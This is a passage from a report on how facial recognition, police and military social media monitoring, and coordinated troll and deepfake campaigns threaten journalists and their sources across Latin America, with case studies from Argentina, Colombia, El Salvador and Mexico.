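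In 2022, when Javier Milei was an opposition member of Congress, he shared on social media that year's ruling against the Buenos Aires facial recognition system. His party's 2023 election platform proposed a national database of wanted people linked to facial recognition cameras. In 2024 his government set up an AI unit in the security ministry whose official tasks include facial recognition and real-time image analysis. The ministry later said that four of the five federal forces had no active systems connected with the unit, but the four did not include the Federal Police.

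#### Drones at demonstrations

The ministry bought 69 drones in 2024. When the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, presented them in September 2025, she said they had no facial recognition and had "nothing to do with demonstrations". Television footage from six months earlier shows the Federal Police using one of the drones at a protest outside Congress.

In February 2026 the Federal Police published a video, filmed during a demonstration, about how they use drones. An officer explains that the cameras' zoom helps them record images for later processing and facial recognition, "and so identify people". The police can send the images to someone with facial recognition software even if, as Bullrich said, the drones do not recognise faces themselves.

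This video is the region's clearest official evidence linking facial recognition to protests. It shows how the police intend to use their footage, but not that they have identified a particular protester or reporter. When Amnesty International asked how the police store and process the images, the ministry refused to answer, citing national security.

A government protocol from December 2023 also instructs federal forces to film road-blocking protests and identify their "authors, accomplices and instigators". Reporters, photographers and the people they interview inevitably appear in the same footage.

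#### Clearview AI

In October 2025 the security ministry paid $33,500 for a licence from Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet. The city government of Buenos Aires and the city's prosecutors also bought access that year. Clearview says its database has more than 70 billion images from news sites, social media and other public pages. These could easily include reporters' byline photographs and their sources' holiday pictures.

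A search of such a large collection will often produce wrong candidates, so an expert needs to check the results. For example, with a false match rate of one in 400 million, comparing one face with 70 billion images would give about 175 false matches. That rate is not a measurement of Clearview's software.

Data protection authorities in several European countries have fined Clearview for collecting and using people's biometric data without a legal basis. The fines include €20 million in France and €30.5 million in the Netherlands. Amnesty International found no evidence of how the Argentine agencies use their licences, and Clearview did not reply to Amnesty's questions.

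Amnesty International argues that using facial recognition to search recordings is as dangerous as using it live, and wants both banned. Searching recordings may be worse for journalists' sources, since police could identify everyone a reporter spoke to. But a search that requires a judge's approval should leave a record that a lawyer can later challenge. The protection depends on whether police always seek approval, which outsiders cannot currently check.

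### Mexico's biometric identity law

Mexico is building a national register that could make unknown faces much easier to identify. A reform published on 16 July 2025 changed the law on missing people and the population law (Universidad Iberoamericana, *CURP biométrica y Plataforma Única de Identidad*, 2025). According to the law firm CCN (2025), the reform allows the interior ministry to add biometric data to the CURP, the population registry code, and makes the new version a mandatory national identity document. The data include fingerprints and a photograph.

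The government justifies the register mainly as a way to find and identify missing people. Authorities will check identities through a new system, the Unified Identity Platform. The interior ministry issued the platform's operating rules in November 2025, according to Universidad Iberoamericana's *Lineamientos Plataforma Única de Identidad* (2025).

Courts have disagreed about whether people can refuse to give their data while legal challenges continue. One federal court upheld a temporary suspension for a man who did not want to hand over his fingerprints and photograph, El Cronista reports. The order protects only him, although the paper's headline suggests that the court blocked the whole scheme. Another court revoked a suspension for a citizen who had refused to register biometric data to keep a phone line, ruling that the interest of society came first, according to El Cronista. Neither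 decision settles whether the law is constitutional.

The reform creates a register but no network of facial recognition cameras. Mexico City has a separate system of cameras with automated image analysis, and no published account of the reform describes a connection between the register and those cameras. Buenos Aires shows why a future connection would matter. That city could request data from a national registry on people no court was looking for.

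The register may also be linked to records of mobile phone users. An official with access to both could use a photograph of a reporter's source to find the source's name and phone number, which is all that some phone-tracking tools need. Nobody has shown that this has happened in Mexico. Criminals might also try to gain access, since a cartel's hacker got into Mexico City's cameras.

### Smaller cities and other countries

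Facial recognition has continued to spread in Argentina despite court defeats in Buenos Aires. Brodersen (2025) reports in the newspaper *Clarín* that several provinces are introducing systems like the one suspended in the capital. In December 2025, Buenos Aires also signed a contract worth about $5 million for software that analyses video and manages alerts, but this does not prove that the city has restarted facial recognition.

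Paraguay's telecommunications regulator has a fund meant to improve internet access in poorly served areas. The *Informe conjunto*, a submission to a United Nations review by the digital-rights groups TEDIC, APC and Derechos Digitales, says the fund paid for facial recognition cameras that went to municipalities and the interior ministry. Only 27.9% of rural homes had an internet connection in 2023. The submission does not describe any use of the cameras against reporters.

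### What reporters and their sources risk

None of these court findings, official statistics or investigations contains a confirmed case of police using facial recognition to find or follow a particular journalist in Latin America. The closest is the reported access to journalists' data in Buenos Aires, which involved a registry rather than a facial recognition match on the street.

It may still have happened. A face match leaves traces only in the police's own system, whereas spyware can leave them on the victim's phone. An outsider would need the watchlist, the search logs or a witness to detect a match. The Buenos Aires findings emerged only because a court ordered a technical examination.

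Facial recognition poses a risk to protest coverage mainly because of what the systems can do and how the authorities have behaved. Buenos Aires added thousands of people to its system without the required court orders, and Argentina's Federal Police say they film demonstrations partly to identify people. Neither fact proves that reporters are targets, but together they give sources reason to worry about being filmed next to a reporter.

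Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires about surveillance in late 2025, including reporters, photographers, activists and pensioners. It concludes that the risk of being identified and followed limits how journalists cover events and protect their sources. The sample is small, and the researchers chose people connected with the protests outside Congress, so the interviews cannot show how common these effects are. Interviewees also feared police violence, including rubber bullets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of cameras.

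The cameras are hard to avoid because Buenos Aires does not publish their locations. In October 2025, Amnesty International and other groups organized volunteers to map those within eight blocks of Congress using Google Street View. Such a map can help a reporter choose where to meet a source, but it will not include drones, cameras on vehicles, or cameras installed after the Street View images were taken.

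## Monitoring of social media by police and armies

Reporters have a harder time avoiding social media monitoring than cameras, because they have to publish their work and many also use social media to find stories and contacts. Police officers and soldiers who collect a reporter's posts can learn where the reporter has been and whom they know. This often starts as cyberpatrolling, which is monitoring without a specific suspect, and becomes profiling when an officer opens a file on a named person. Security forces call both practices open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collection of information that anyone can lawfully see.

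### From a post to a profile

Software can easily collect posts by copying everything public that contains a chosen word or comes from a chosen account. El Salvador's police bought the web-intelligence platform Tangles together with Webloc. Tangles covers Facebook, X, TikTok, Telegram, Tinder and many other services, according to US contract documents that Citizen Lab reviewed.

An analyst then has to work out who is behind each account. Tangles lets users search for matching accounts by name, phone number, email address or username. A leaked proposal for the Salvadoran contract also offers a search by photograph, which relies on facial recognition. People make the job easier by reusing usernames and profile pictures, and language models can now help link accounts whose owners reused neither.

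To map someone's contacts, the software counts the people who reply to them, share their posts or appear in their photographs. Tangles can also group people by mutual friends or workplace. This is mostly counting and doesn't need AI. The map shows who interacts with whom but not why, so a source, a cousin and a stranger who argues with every post can look the same.

Some systems score posts for tone, or people for "risk". Amnesty International summarises the 2025 findings of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' special rapporteur for freedom of expression. According to the rapporteur, states in the region have hired private firms to analyse social media and have classified users by their opinion of the government.

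Finally, someone writes a summary, called a "target card" in Tangles. A senior officer may read only the summary, not the posts, and could therefore mistake a guess from an earlier step for a fact.

### What the software gets wrong

Keyword tools search for words regardless of their meaning. In Colombia and Ecuador, *vacuna* means both a vaccine and an extortion payment, so a search for extortion will also return health reporting. Keyword tools also can't recognise irony, and they can't distinguish a gang member who makes a threat from a reporter who quotes it, because both posts contain the same words.

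Older classifiers are machine-learning programs trained on thousands of posts already labelled "threat" or "not a threat", or "positive" or "negative". They can use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings of *vacuna* apart if their training posts included both. They can still misclassify slang from another country or a new generation, and they tend to misclassify irony. For example, they may label "Another triumph for the general" as positive even when it appears above a story about his arrest. Articles that quote threats are also difficult to classify because they contain much of the same language as a threat.

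Large language models handle all three problems much better because they can process a whole thread and use what they have learned about how people write. They still miss jokes that depend on a picture they weren't given or on last night's local news. They can also merge two people with the same name, or invent plausible details to fill gaps in someone's biography. An officer is less likely to question a mistake in a well-written paragraph than a strange keyword match.

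A model that interprets text more accurately can still produce misleading results if the question is badly framed. If an officer asks for a reporter's "links to armed groups", the model may accurately list every guerrilla the reporter has interviewed, and the list will look like evidence of collaboration. Human analysts make the same mistake, as the Colombian army did.

### Colombia

In May 2020 the magazine *Semana* revealed a large monitoring operation by Colombian military intelligence. CPJ's *Colombian military monitored local, international journalists, Semana reports* (2020) puts the number of targets at more than 130, including more than 30 journalists. Five years later the Inspector General's Office (Procuraduría General de la Nación), which disciplines public officials, ruled on part of the case. Its *Fallo de primera instancia* (2025) reproduces some of the orders, which makes it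 unusually good evidence of how a profile is compiled.

#### A file on an interviewer

On 3 March 2019, María Alejandra Villamizar of the broadcaster Caracol interviewed Pablo Beltrán, a leader of the ELN guerrillas, in Havana. Beltrán was the target of an army intelligence operation. On 4 May, a colonel asked a battalion for the journalist's name and location so that the army could gather open-source intelligence (OSINT) on her and, if possible, arrange to question her about Beltrán. The request passed through several units, and the Cyber Intelligence Battalion delivered its findings on 18 October.

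The battalion had found Villamizar's home address, phone numbers, work history and details of her marriage. It also reported which followers interacted with her most, among them an official ELN account. She had been on the government's team in peace talks with the ELN in 2016 and 2017, which offers an innocent explanation for the interaction. The file also recorded that in 2014 she had publicly complained that military intelligence had committed irregularities against her.

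#### A search for sources

The army's interest in Nicholas Casey, a *New York Times* reporter, was more directly about his sources. Sergeant José Luis Cadena testified that a colonel told him in May 2019 to look for supposed links between Casey and armed groups, because Casey had repeatedly reached the areas where they operated. Through Casey's posts, Cadena found Federico Ríos, a photographer who had travelled with Casey. The army collected information on eight people connected to Casey, including a retired colonel.

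Cadena said he mapped these contacts because the army wanted to know who was telling Casey about "false positives", civilians whom soldiers had killed and passed off as guerrillas. He presented the results to Brigadier General Gonzalo Ernesto García Luna, who had them printed.

Lawyers for the accused officers said this profiling never took place. The disciplinary chamber believed Cadena, partly because he had admitted to irregular work that could get him punished too. He also handed over a USB stick containing profiles. His testimony is good evidence that the army was looking for Casey's sources, but not that it found any. Cadena said that the software showed only indirect associations and that he did not profile any serving soldiers.

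Cadena profiled other reporters on similarly thin grounds. He compiled a file on the journalist Andrea Aldana because she had interviewed ELN members, and files on Venezuelan journalists because they had supposedly promoted protests. He received only the Villamizar order in writing. He received the others in person, by phone or over WhatsApp, so there would be little record of them without his testimony.

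FLIP's *Office of the Inspector General sanctions nine Army members for their role* (2025) adds that the army used social media monitoring and "listening" software. FLIP, Colombia's Foundation for Press Freedom, represented some of the victims. No published evidence shows that AI selected these journalists or wrote their profiles. Investigators are handling a separate allegation that the army intercepted journalists' communications, partly with a StingRay, a device that imitates a phone mast.

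#### The ruling and its consequences

The legal basis for the army's work was Law 1621 of 2013, which limits intelligence to protecting sovereignty, national security and the constitutional order, and requires collection to be necessary, suitable and proportionate. The officers' lawyers argued that the army had read only public sources and that Villamizar was a means of reaching Beltrán, not a target. The chamber answered that interviewing a guerrilla does not make a journalist a legitimate subject of intelligence, and that Villamizar's marriage had no bearing on national security.

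But the chamber rejected the most serious charge in Villamizar's case because the charging document did not specify which rights the officers had violated, and no real harm to her constitutional rights was proved at the hearing. FLIP says in its summary that the officers violated fundamental rights, which goes further than the chamber did in her case.

FLIP reports that nine officers received suspensions and bans from public office of three to six months. Eight faced charges over the journalists. The ruling mentions the ninth, Major Mauricio Quintero, in connection with a separate episode at the tax agency. FLIP considered the penalties too light and said it would appeal part of the decision. As of May 2025, it saw no significant progress in the criminal investigation.

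The journalists suffered more lasting effects. According to FLIP, they experienced fear and panic attacks, one left the country, and some abandoned investigations into the armed conflict and public corruption. These effects came from the whole affair, including the alleged interceptions, so they can't be attributed to OSINT alone.

#### The 2021 protests

During the national strike of 2021, the Colombian authorities began monitoring what people posted about the protests. *Patrullas en Internet*, an article by FLIP in Cerosetenta, describes how the Defence Ministry launched a social media campaign called #ColombiaEsMiVerdad ("Colombia is my truth") about a week into the strike. FLIP calls the campaign the start of a cyberpatrolling strategy that influenced the protests.

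The ministry also had a contract worth 898 million pesos, about $240,000 at the time, with a company called Alotrópico. Sur's *El informe de la FLIP* says the contract paid to implement a method called "Transformar Comunicando" ("transforming by communicating"). A communications contract is not evidence that the ministry profiled reporters. FLIP complained that the state had made itself the judge of what was true online. A ministry can damage a reporter's credibility by publicly calling their story about police violence false, even if it has not profiled them.

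### Argentina

Argentine governments of different parties have written rules for cyberpatrolling. Amnesty International traces the first protocol to 2018, when Patricia Bullrich was security minister under President Mauricio Macri. The next government replaced it in 2020 and repealed the replacement two years later, saying it had been a response to the pandemic. Argentina then had no protocol until May 2024, when Bullrich, again security minister, issued Resolution 428.

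This protocol covers threats, harassment, sexual offences, human trafficking, terrorism and several other crimes, as well as searches for missing people. It refers to the constitution and the data protection law. In *Libertad vs. seguridad*, the legal scholar Marcelo Riquert discusses it as a set of new limits on cyberpatrolling. Written rules do give courts a standard for judging police conduct, but the protocol's list ends with "any other crime" that police can learn of through cyberspace, so it excludes very little.

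A June 2025 decree went further and made cyberpatrolling an official function of the Federal Police. Officers may monitor open social networks and public websites to prevent crime, without a judge's authorisation. A month later the ministry issued rules for undercover agents who use invented identities online. Those rules apply to criminal investigations, but an officer can easily move from reading public posts to joining a private conversation.

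#### The AI unit

The tasks of the security ministry's AI unit, created in July 2024, include patrolling open social networks. In the founding resolution, the Ministerio de Seguridad (2024) cites the cyberpatrolling protocol issued two months earlier. The unit may also analyse online activity in bulk and use machine learning to predict crime. Santiago González Bellengeri, the official in charge, described its purpose more modestly in La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024), saying it would use AI to improve procedures already under way.

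The unit has few public results from its first two years. In June 2025 the ministry told Amnesty International that it was still drafting the unit's internal rules and assessing how to organise it. In February 2026 the ministry said that most federal forces had no active systems connected with the unit, but its statement left out the Federal Police, which the 2025 decree allows to patrol social networks.

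In October 2025 the ministry paid $239,013 for a licence for the investigation platform Maltego, about seven times what it paid for Clearview AI. The cybercrime directorate, which houses the AI unit, took part in the purchase. In its specifications, the ministry asked for data from more than a hundred open sources, including social networks, leaked databases and personal contact details. It also required real-time AI-assisted monitoring, analysis of links between people and the ability to produce profiles.

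These specifications describe the software the ministry wanted but do not identify the people it has watched. They also required the software to log its use. If that feature works, a court could find out whether officers searched for a reporter. This would have been very hard to establish in the Colombian army's case, because the orders were verbal.

No published evidence shows that the AI unit has profiled a journalist. The effects on reporters that Amnesty International describes come from a general belief that the state is watching. Some of the people it interviewed had moved to more secure messaging services or toned down their posts. The belief that the state is watching can change behaviour even if the unit barely functions. As with the cameras, fear of police violence may also play a part.

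### El Salvador

Tangles could have helped someone choose which Salvadoran journalists' phones to infect with Pegasus, since it can show which reporters cover the same subject and who talks to them. But nothing published shows that the police used it this way, or names a reporter they profiled with it. The legal basis for the police's use of Tangles is unclear. The legislature authorised undercover police operations online only in February 2022, after the period in which *El Faro* documented use of the tools.

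More is known about how customers elsewhere used products from Cobwebs, the company that developed Tangles. The US Department of Homeland Security used Tangles to compile files on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland in 2020. In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, banned Cobwebs. Meta said Cobwebs customers had used accounts to trick their way into closed groups, and had frequently targeted activists, opposition politicians and officials in Mexico and Hong Kong.

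Cobwebs called Meta's report false and said, "We do not provide avatars" (fake online identities). That is hard to reconcile with the leaked Salvadoran proposal, which offers "avatar management" and "virtual agents" through the company's Lynx tool. Posting only in a closed group does little to protect a journalist if the police can join under a false name.

Penlink, which now sells Tangles, advertises it as powered by "AI". The term could refer to the face search, a language model or something much simpler, and it does not show what the Salvadoran version did in 2021.

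### Venezuela

Venezuela's government has asked citizens to do some of the monitoring. VenApp began as an app for reporting power cuts and other problems with public services. After the disputed presidential election of 28 July 2024, Nicolás Maduro, then president, urged supporters to use it to report protesters. Apple and Google soon removed it from their app stores. Such an app does not need AI, because the neighbour who files the report supplies the name and often the address.

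Venezuelan prosecutors could already charge people for social media posts under the 2017 law against hatred, which carries prison sentences of up to 20 years. The law's definition of hatred is vague enough to include ordinary criticism of officials.

In August 2024 a group of Venezuelan news outlets began using AI-generated presenters so that no reporter had to appear on camera. This is a rare case of AI protecting journalists from surveillance, although it doesn't protect the people who gather the news. It is hard to know how many journalists the authorities have arrested because of a post or a report through the app. The police may already have known the journalist, and prosecutors need not state in an indictment for "hatred" who first pointed out the message. The 16 detentions in 2025 therefore may not all have resulted from online monitoring.

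### Are public posts fair game?

Officials argue that public posts carry no expectation of privacy. They have a point, since an officer who reads such a post learns nothing its author was trying to hide. Police also have good reasons to read public posts, such as spotting a threat against a reporter without having to wait for a judge's permission. Argentina's 2025 decree follows this reasoning. The Colombian army's manual likewise describes OSINT as non-intrusive, and the Procuraduría General de la Nación accepted that it requires no court order.

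Critics object more to police and armies systematically collecting public posts than to their reading them. In a 2020 statement on the Colombian case, which FLIP quotes, the Inter-American rapporteur's office wrote that leaving public traces online "does not entitle the State to systematically collect that evidence", except where specific circumstances justify it. Amnesty International argues that automated collection can reveal movements, opinions and relationships that no single post discloses. Alimonti (2026) explains in *Enfrentando la vigilancia digital arbitraria en las Américas* that the Inter-American Court has also recognised people's freedom to decide how much of their private life to reveal, and when.

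Villamizar's case shows the limits of the official argument. She wanted people to see her interview, so she had no privacy claim against a colonel who watched it or even kept a copy. Her address, phone numbers and marriage are different because, even if each was public somewhere, a stranger could use a file that combines them to find her and work out whom to pressure.

The argument that people give up their privacy by posting publicly is weaker still for a journalist's contacts. A retired colonel who replies to a reporter's post accepts that others will see the reply, but he has not agreed to appear on a chart of possible sources. Other people may be on the chart without having posted anything, because the reporter tagged them or the software inferred a connection from mutual friends. The reporter can't give up those people's privacy. The inference may also be wrong, and a journalist has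 little control over who follows her.

The critics also have difficulty saying when collection becomes "systematic". An army press office that keeps every article about the army is collecting systematically, and few people would call that spying. The Colombian ruling offers a way around this, which is to consider the purpose of the collection. The chamber accepted that the information on Villamizar was public but still found the officers at fault, because one interview was no reason to open a file on her.

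This test works only if someone records the reason before the search begins. The Colombian army did so for Villamizar but not for Casey, and only a sergeant's testimony established why the army was interested in Casey. In Argentina, an officer could satisfy the "any other crime" clause by naming a crime after the search.

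## Coordinated harassment, bots and deepfakes

Unlike most surveillance of a reporter's posts, coordinated harassment is meant to be noticed by the reporter, and often to warn colleagues too. The attackers may be officials, paid workers, volunteers or bots, which are accounts run by software. Researchers generally use "troll" for a person who posts abuse or provocation. Most campaigns mix these kinds of attacker, which makes it hard to establish who started or paid for them.

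### One campaign from start to finish

Julia Mengolini founded and directs Futuröck, an Argentine radio station. In 2023 she said on a political comedy programme that Javier Milei, then a presidential candidate, was in love with his sister and lived with eight dogs. Milei sued her for slander, and a judge dismissed the case because the matter was of public interest.

Two years after Mengolini made comments in May 2023, Milei's supporters started a campaign against her and circulated an AI-made video that presented her and her brother as a couple. Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, trolls target Argentine journalist with smear campaign* reports that, according to posts Milei shared, the supporters were retaliating for the comments.

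In CPJ's *Argentinian journalist waiting to fight President Milei in court after deepfake pornography*, Mengolini says that Lilia Lemoine, a congresswoman close to Milei, was among the first to repost the video. Santiago Oría, who directs the presidency's audiovisual production, reposted it too. By Mengolini's count, Milei posted 93 tweets about her in one weekend, and some of his followers threatened to kill her. A second deepfake, which showed her having sex with her brother, circulated less openly. She says trolls would send the link to anyone who asked.

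A photo caption in the CPJ interview says that Milei shared the sexual deepfake. Mengolini says only that Milei amplified the attack involving the first video, so the caption probably confuses the two.

Mengolini has kept working, but she no longer looks at her mentions on X. She says her account there, which has 250,000 followers, has become impossible to find, and she doesn't know who was responsible. One possible cause is mass reporting, in which many users complain about an account or post to get it removed. Voces del Sur lists this among the tactics used against journalists in Ecuador. During the worst of the attack, Mengolini developed an intestinal disorder, which she attributes to stress.

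Her team traced who posted the first video and who spread it, and concluded that Milei led the network. She filed a criminal complaint against him and more than 20 other people for offences including threats, incitement to hatred and embezzlement of public funds. MercoPress' *Argentine prosecutor charges President Javier Milei over threats and defamation against journalist* (2025) makes the case sound more advanced than it is. Mengolini later told CPJ that no judge had taken it up, so the prosecutor seems only to have opened an investigation.

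The reposts were public, so they are fairly easy to prove. To prove embezzlement, investigators would need contracts, payrolls or a witness, and Mengolini's side has published no such evidence. A map of who reposted whom also can't show who gave the orders.

Other campaigns have spread journalists' personal details. In Brazil, a false story blamed Gabriela Biló and Thaísa Oliveira of the newspaper *Folha* for supplying the Supreme Court with photographs that helped convict a woman who took part in the attacks of 8 January 2023. According to Voces del Sur, both journalists received death threats and had private information published.

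### How researchers detect coordination

Researchers look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. They record what each account posted and when, score every pair of accounts for similarity, and link the most similar ones in a network. Then they discard the weaker links and examine the remaining network.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) examined political videos for signs of coordination. For accounts that promoted the same websites, the researchers kept only the top 2% by eigenvector centrality. An account scores high on this measure if it resembles many accounts that themselves resemble many others. One group of accounts posted identical material supporting a candidate within five minutes of each other, without hashtags. Other clues were shared or strange usernames and copies of the same synthetic voice.

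Timing can be strong evidence of coordination. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so if two accounts each post once a day at a random moment, the chance that both post in the same period is 1 in 288. The chance that they do so five days running is about one in two trillion.

This calculation is valid only if the two accounts act independently, and a president's real supporters don't. If both get a notification when he insults a reporter, they may reply within the same five minutes every time without ever having been in contact. They may also repeat his words, which makes their posts look copied from each other. Timing and repeated text are therefore least useful as evidence of coordination just after a leader has posted, when most of the abuse arrives.

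An account's history can help identify coordinated manipulation. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) measured how much accounts changed what they posted over time, comparing 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 genuine users. Most genuine users changed little. The bots varied more and often switched content, although many would have looked normal to someone checking them one at a time. An account that promoted a singer in March and attacked a reporter in June would stand out in such a test, but neither a devoted supporter nor a paid troll who had posted about the president every day for years would.

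Coordination among accounts does not prove that they are automated. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) cites earlier research that found little or no correlation between coordination and automation. Fans of a pop group can coordinate as closely as trolls, and people run the accounts in both cases.

Social media companies have had to adjust their rules for the same reason. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces how Meta's definitions changed. In 2019, Meta's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" covered operations that relied on fake accounts. In 2021 it added a category for networks of mostly real users who organise to break its rules and cause harm, and another for mass harassment of people at heightened risk offline. A hundred real people who choose a target in a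 chat group would not break the 2019 rule but could break the later ones.

None of these methods can detect payment. The Argentine investigative journalist Ivy Cángaro faced an online attack in February 2023 while a drone flew into her patio. She later argued that ordinary users would not pay $200 a year for a verified X account themselves. Some surely do, so this is weak evidence of funding. The drone is more worrying because it suggests somebody knew where she lived.

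### El Salvador: testimony from paid trolls

The best evidence of a paid operation in the region comes from people who worked in one and told Reuters about it in 2022. Reuters' *Report on Trolls, Propaganda and Fear Stoke Bukele's Media Machine* describes how dozens of paid workers used hundreds of anonymous accounts and bots to praise President Nayib Bukele and deride opponents and journalists. According to Latin Times' *Bukele Offers Prisoner Swap Deal to Maduro*, three former workers, one of them a communications expert, said that officials, including ministers, oversaw the work and that some of it took place in government buildings.

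The sources were anonymous because they feared retribution, so outsiders can't check their contracts. But several people gave similar first-hand accounts of working in the operation, which an analysis of posting times can't provide. Bukele's communications secretary did not answer Reuters' questions about it.

Other evidence fits their story. El Salvador Now's *The troll army in favor of Nayib tweets up to 20 hours* (2023) describes a network centred on Bukele's official account. A single account in the network could post 30 messages an hour, and the trolls were active for up to 20 hours a day. An account that kept up both rates would post 600 messages a day. Nobody does that by hand for long, so the busiest accounts probably used software or had several people working in shifts. A US State Department report quoted in Global Voices' *President Bukele harasses independent journalists on Twitter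 in El Salvador* (2023) also mentions paid influencers and "likely bot farms".

By 2025, much of the harassment was open. Voces del Sur attributes 31.7% of that year's Salvadoran alerts to "para-state" actors, a category that includes pro-government influencers. It says one of these influencers coordinates attacks on journalists from a personal X account. Bukele takes part too, and has called *El Faro* a "pamphlet" that publishes fake news. CPJ reports that Salvadoran journalists also face doxxing.

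### Argentina: the president as the main source

In Argentina, much of the hostility comes from President Javier Milei himself. In 2025, Voces del Sur recorded 139 alerts there for stigmatising speech, which covers public attacks meant to discredit journalists or outlets. This was the most of any country, and state actors were responsible for 136 of the alerts. Milei's slogan, "We don't hate journalists enough", became a hashtag.

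The network also says that Milei personally made 99.4% of these statements, which can't be right, because the state as a whole accounts for only 97.8%. Milei took part in 42.8% of Argentina's 278 alerts of all kinds, or about 119, so he can have been involved in at most 86% of the stigmatising ones.

His supporters go further than he does. On 7 June 2025, Journalist's Day in Argentina, an X user replied to a press-freedom campaign that the best journalist is one who ends up at the bottom of the river. According to Voces del Sur, pro-government accounts then amplified the message.

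An older Argentine case has better evidence about who was behind the threats. Luciana Peker, a feminist writer, received threats after covering the actress Thelma Fardin's 2018 rape complaint. One read, "You deserve to be next." lavaca's *Ciberacoso a periodistas mujeres* (2024) says prosecutors found that somebody had registered one of the phone numbers in Fardin's name, and traced another to people connected with the security forces. Peker says a judge found that the attacks were organised. The investigation then stalled, and she left the country.

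In CPJ's *Argentinian journalism stifled by President Milei’s public attacks, government repression* (2026), Peker says that some of those responsible for the campaign now hold important positions in Milei's government. Her legal complaint dates from 2021, two years before he took office, so his government can't have started the campaign. A phone number connected to a security force also doesn't show that the force ordered anything.

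### Brazil: measuring a hostile hashtag

Media reports accused Jair Bolsonaro, when he was president of Brazil, of running a "hate cabinet", a group that organised online attacks on critical journalists. He denied it. *Applying Word Embeddings to Measure Valence in Information Operations Targeting Journalists* (Broniatowski, 2022) tested whether such attacks change how Twitter users write about the targeted journalists.

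Broniatowski collected 355,068 tweets from June to September 2021 with the hashtag #GloboLixo, roughly "Globo is trash", which Bolsonaro's supporters used against the country's largest broadcaster. A program turned every word and username into a list of 300 numbers, so that terms used in similar contexts received similar lists. Each journalist then got a score:

*score = (average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words) ÷ standard deviation of all those similarities*

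A low score means the journalist's name appears in contexts similar to those of the negative words. Each journalist had separate scores for pleasantness, trustworthiness and "purity", a scale whose negative words express moral disgust. The 37 women scored significantly lower than the 21 men on all three.

This is good evidence that users of the hashtag wrote about women and men differently, but it does not show that a hate cabinet existed, because the method does not distinguish paid trolls from angry viewers.

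In the ABIN case, the Federal Police found that a group had used fake profiles and spread disinformation. These findings are stronger evidence of organisation, although the courts have not ruled on the attacks on journalists.

### Mexico and Nicaragua

The largest figure for bots in the region comes from Gastón Douek, an Argentine political consultant who says he ran them. In an interview with the newspaper La Nación, quoted by lavaca, he said his team had built a network of 150,000 automated accounts in Mexico in 2012, and that Twitter once removed 48,000 of them in a day. Douek had a commercial reason to boast, and he was describing a political operation, not specifically attacks on reporters. But fake support is cheap to buy. ProPublica reporters posing as customers bought 10,000 retweets for $45.

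Evidence about harassment of the Mexican press is more recent but less informative about who runs the accounts. Voces del Sur recorded 36 sex-based alerts in Mexico in 2025, four-fifths of them online. It attributes the online alerts to coordinated campaigns of misogynist comments and threats of sexual violence, but does not publish the network data others would need to check whether the campaigns were coordinated.

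One of the clearest platform takedown reports came in November 2021, days before Nicaragua's presidential election, when Meta announced that it had removed more than 900 Facebook accounts belonging to a troll farm run by the government and the ruling party. Much of the staff worked for the telecommunications regulator. Platforms can see login records and internet addresses that outside researchers cannot, so their attributions to institutions carry more weight, even though they do not publish all the data.

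In 2025, state or para-state actors carried out seven in ten of the online verbal, written and digital attacks on journalists in Nicaragua. But people with no known government link were behind seven of the year's last ten alerts of any kind. The local monitor suggests that the campaigns may still have been coordinated or that ordinary people may have absorbed the official view of journalists, but it can't say which.

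### How much of the hostility is online

Voces del Sur gives the share of all 2025 alerts that occurred online for several countries:

| Country | Share of alerts that occurred online |
|---|---|
| El Salvador | 65.8% |
| Costa Rica | 60.9% |
| Nicaragua | 58.7% |
| Chile | 45.6% |
| Peru | 19.4% |

The Salvadoran figure is uncertain. The country chapter gives 64.5% but describes this as 147 of 205 alerts, which is 72%. By any of these figures, most recorded attacks in El Salvador happened online.

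These shares show where attacks took place, but not whether they were coordinated or automated. One senator's insult on X counts as an online attack. A high online share can also mean that few journalists are left to attack in person. Most of El Salvador's large critical outlets have closed or gone into exile, and independent journalism has disappeared from 11 departments in Nicaragua. Four reporters were murdered in Peru that year, so its low online share doesn't mean that reporters there are safer.

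In Chile, the online attacks came mostly from people outside the state. During the presidential campaign, anonymous accounts and opposition politicians were prominent among the attackers.

### What women journalists face

A study by the Argentine fact-checking site Chequeado found that women journalists received about four attacks per post and men almost two, according to lavaca's summary. About a third of the attacks were strongly misogynist. Unlike total counts, these per-post rates account for differences in how much people post.

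In El Salvador, according to Voces del Sur, attackers tend to accuse male journalists of crimes or political ties, and female journalists of getting their jobs through sexual favours. Colombian journalists have seen edited pictures showing them in rubbish bags or with bullet wounds. In Chile, a journalist who moderated a presidential debate faced a wave of misogynist abuse after a tense exchange with one candidate.

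Monitoring groups' tallies miss most of this harassment. The country chapters of the Voces del Sur report contain just under 140 sex-based alerts for 2025, only five of them from Argentina. Yet LatAm Journalism Review's *Online violence silences women journalists in Argentina* reports that almost two-thirds of the more than 400 Argentine journalists in an Amnesty International study said they had suffered digital violence. The study covers more than one year and isn't limited to sexist attacks, but the gap is far too big for those differences to explain fully. Voces del Sur warns that its members are at different stages in recording sex-based attacks, so the difference between Mexico's 36 alerts and Argentina's five may reflect how monitors record attacks more than conditions in each country.

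Online violence led 45% of the women journalists and media workers surveyed to censor themselves on social media, up from 30% in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO report warns AI-driven abuse threatens women journalists globally*. About a quarter had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression connected with the abuse. These figures are worldwide, and people who have suffered abuse may be more likely to answer such a survey. In Argentina, lavaca describes journalists who now use their accounts only to publish and never reply to anyone, which helps them avoid trolls but also cuts them off from readers who might have tips.

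Fewer than 40% of countries have laws that protect women from cyber harassment or cyberstalking, according to World Bank data cited by UN News (2026). Existing laws can sometimes be used against an identifiable attacker. Women Press Freedom's *Argentina* reports that a court convicted an influencer called Danann of harassing a journalist on social media, a month after his conviction for discrimination against a transgender woman. Courts can do much less when the harassment comes from hundreds of anonymous accounts that each post a single insult.

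### Deepfakes of journalists

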